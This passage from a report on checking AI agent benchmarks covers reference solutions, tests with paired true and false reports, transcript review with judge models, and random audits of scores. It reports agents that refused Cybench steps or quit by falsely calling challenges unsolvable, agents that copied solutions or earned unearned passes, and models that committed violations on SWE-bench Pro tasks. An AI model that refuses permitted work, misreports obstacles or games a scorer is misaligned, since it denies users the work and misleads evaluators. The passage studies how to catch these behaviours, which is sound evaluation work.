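**Reference solutions.** BIABench also submits its own ground truth as if an agent had produced it. Every task with a ground-truth file scored about 1.0, so an agent can get full marks on those tasks. One task has no such file and can't be tested this way.

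Checking that the reference solution passes can't detect tests that are too narrow. SWE-bench's tests were written for the human fix that serves as its reference, so the reference passes even if every other correct fix fails. A better check is to run a second solution, written by someone who has read only the task description. Where the description left out the function name, that person would probably have chosen a different one, and the failed import would have revealed the fault.

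The scorer should also reject work that is nearly right. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, accepts a task only if the reference solution passes all its tests and a plausible but faulty version fails at least one for the intended reason. It avoids using blank patches or syntax errors as the faulty version because agents don't realistically fail in those ways.

**True and false reports.** These two submissions work best in pairs. Let $w$ be the work and $c$ the agent's comments on it. If the comments aren't what the evaluation measures, changing them shouldn't change the verdict:

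$$f_p(w, c) = f_p(w, c').$$

With the comments held fixed, correct work should score higher than false work:

$$f_p(w_\text{true}, c) > f_p(w_\text{false}, c).$$

The old ComtradeBench scorer failed on both counts. In a calibration test, the stated probability belongs to $w$, not $c$.

**Replays.** As in any rescoring, the evaluator should compare the verdicts item by item and use the judge's stored replies.

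*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* adds several checks on the scoring process. Scoring an attempt twice should give the same verdict and leave the environment unchanged, and the order in which the scorer handles attempts shouldn't matter. If the scorer crashes, it should restore the environment and report the error. The scorer that replayed the reference solution in the agent's environment would have failed the check that the environment is unchanged.

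All of these tests take little compute compared with running an agent, so an evaluator can repeat them after every change to the tasks, scorer or libraries.

### What transcript review adds

Prepared submissions show how the scorer behaves, but they don't show what happened in the real runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a joint paper by staff of the UK and US government AI institutes, METR and other organisations, explains how to review transcripts systematically.

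In one evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, a model scored lower than expected. The team read some low-scoring runs and found that the agent had refused to take important steps or given up halfway. The scorer had correctly recorded failures, since the agent hadn't solved the challenges. But readers could easily have mistaken unwillingness for lack of skill, and no test of the scorer would have shown the difference.

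The team first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found only a few refusals because models refuse in many ways. They then had a judge model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to a complete one. On 400 labelled samples, the judge's $F_1$ for detecting refusals was 0.998. The team also read the results and found agents that had quit by claiming a challenge was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of refusal.

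That accuracy probably won't carry over to less obvious behaviour. Refusals are relatively easy to recognize, and a researcher on the team supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues also warn that judges may miss evidence in long transcripts.

Reviewers should sample both passes and failures, including runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a system solved a hard task but failed an easier one. They should also read runs that the judge didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 passing runs, and a person reads 100 of the other 950 and finds two unearned passes. The judge has probably missed about 19 unearned passes among those 950.

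Judges do less well on harder questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of 9,876 runs of customer-service agents in which judges tried to identify failures from the transcripts. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.65, which means the judge had a 65% chance of rating a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%.

A judge's reported precision can also be misleading, because it depends on how common the fault is in the sample. The judge that Shao and colleagues used to detect copied solutions found 29 of 38 cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs, so its precision was 94% (29 of 31). But about three-quarters of the runs in that sample involved copying. If only 10% had, the same error rates would make about two-thirds of the judge's flags wrong, though this estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 honest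 runs. A person should therefore check each flag before the evaluator changes a verdict.

Some faults leave no trace in the transcript, such as an answer key that changed later or an outside service whose state nobody recorded. In the WildClawBench case, the transcript shows an agent that wrote nothing, which looks like an ordinary failure. A reader can detect the fault only by comparing the transcript with the score.

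### Do tests find only the faults that someone thought of?

A list of prepared submissions can't be complete, because someone has to think of each case, such as a tidy report on false data, before anyone can test for it. Still, a good test can catch more than the fault that inspired it. For example, the rule that comments shouldn't change the verdict applies to any part of the scorer that reads them, including parts the evaluator has forgotten.

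Evaluators can also introduce errors on purpose and count how many the tests catch. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks in a game engine, does this with broken copies of its reference solutions. The original reference solutions passed all 220 runs. Evaluators only need to make changes that are certainly wrong, without predicting how an agent will fail. But an agent that misunderstands the task may write a wrong solution quite unlike a broken copy of a correct one.

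Random checks of real verdicts depend even less on prediction. The reviewer has to recognize a wrong verdict but needn't have foreseen its cause. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ randomly chosen verdicts is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 scores, that suggests an error rate below about 1%. Passes and failures need separate samples, since a mixed sample could easily miss a rare kind of error among the passes. Review can take a lot of labor, as OpenAI's use of six engineers per task shows. Reviewers who share the scorer's misunderstanding of a task will also miss the resulting errors.

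The limit also applies only to the systems and conditions in the sample. On the same 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Luo and colleagues found violations in 2 tasks for GPT-5.1 and 71 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if different test conditions explain part of that increase, an audit of GPT-5.1's passes would have revealed little about the newer model's passes. Each new system therefore needs its own sample. Each fault a reviewer finds can become another submission in the scorer's test set.
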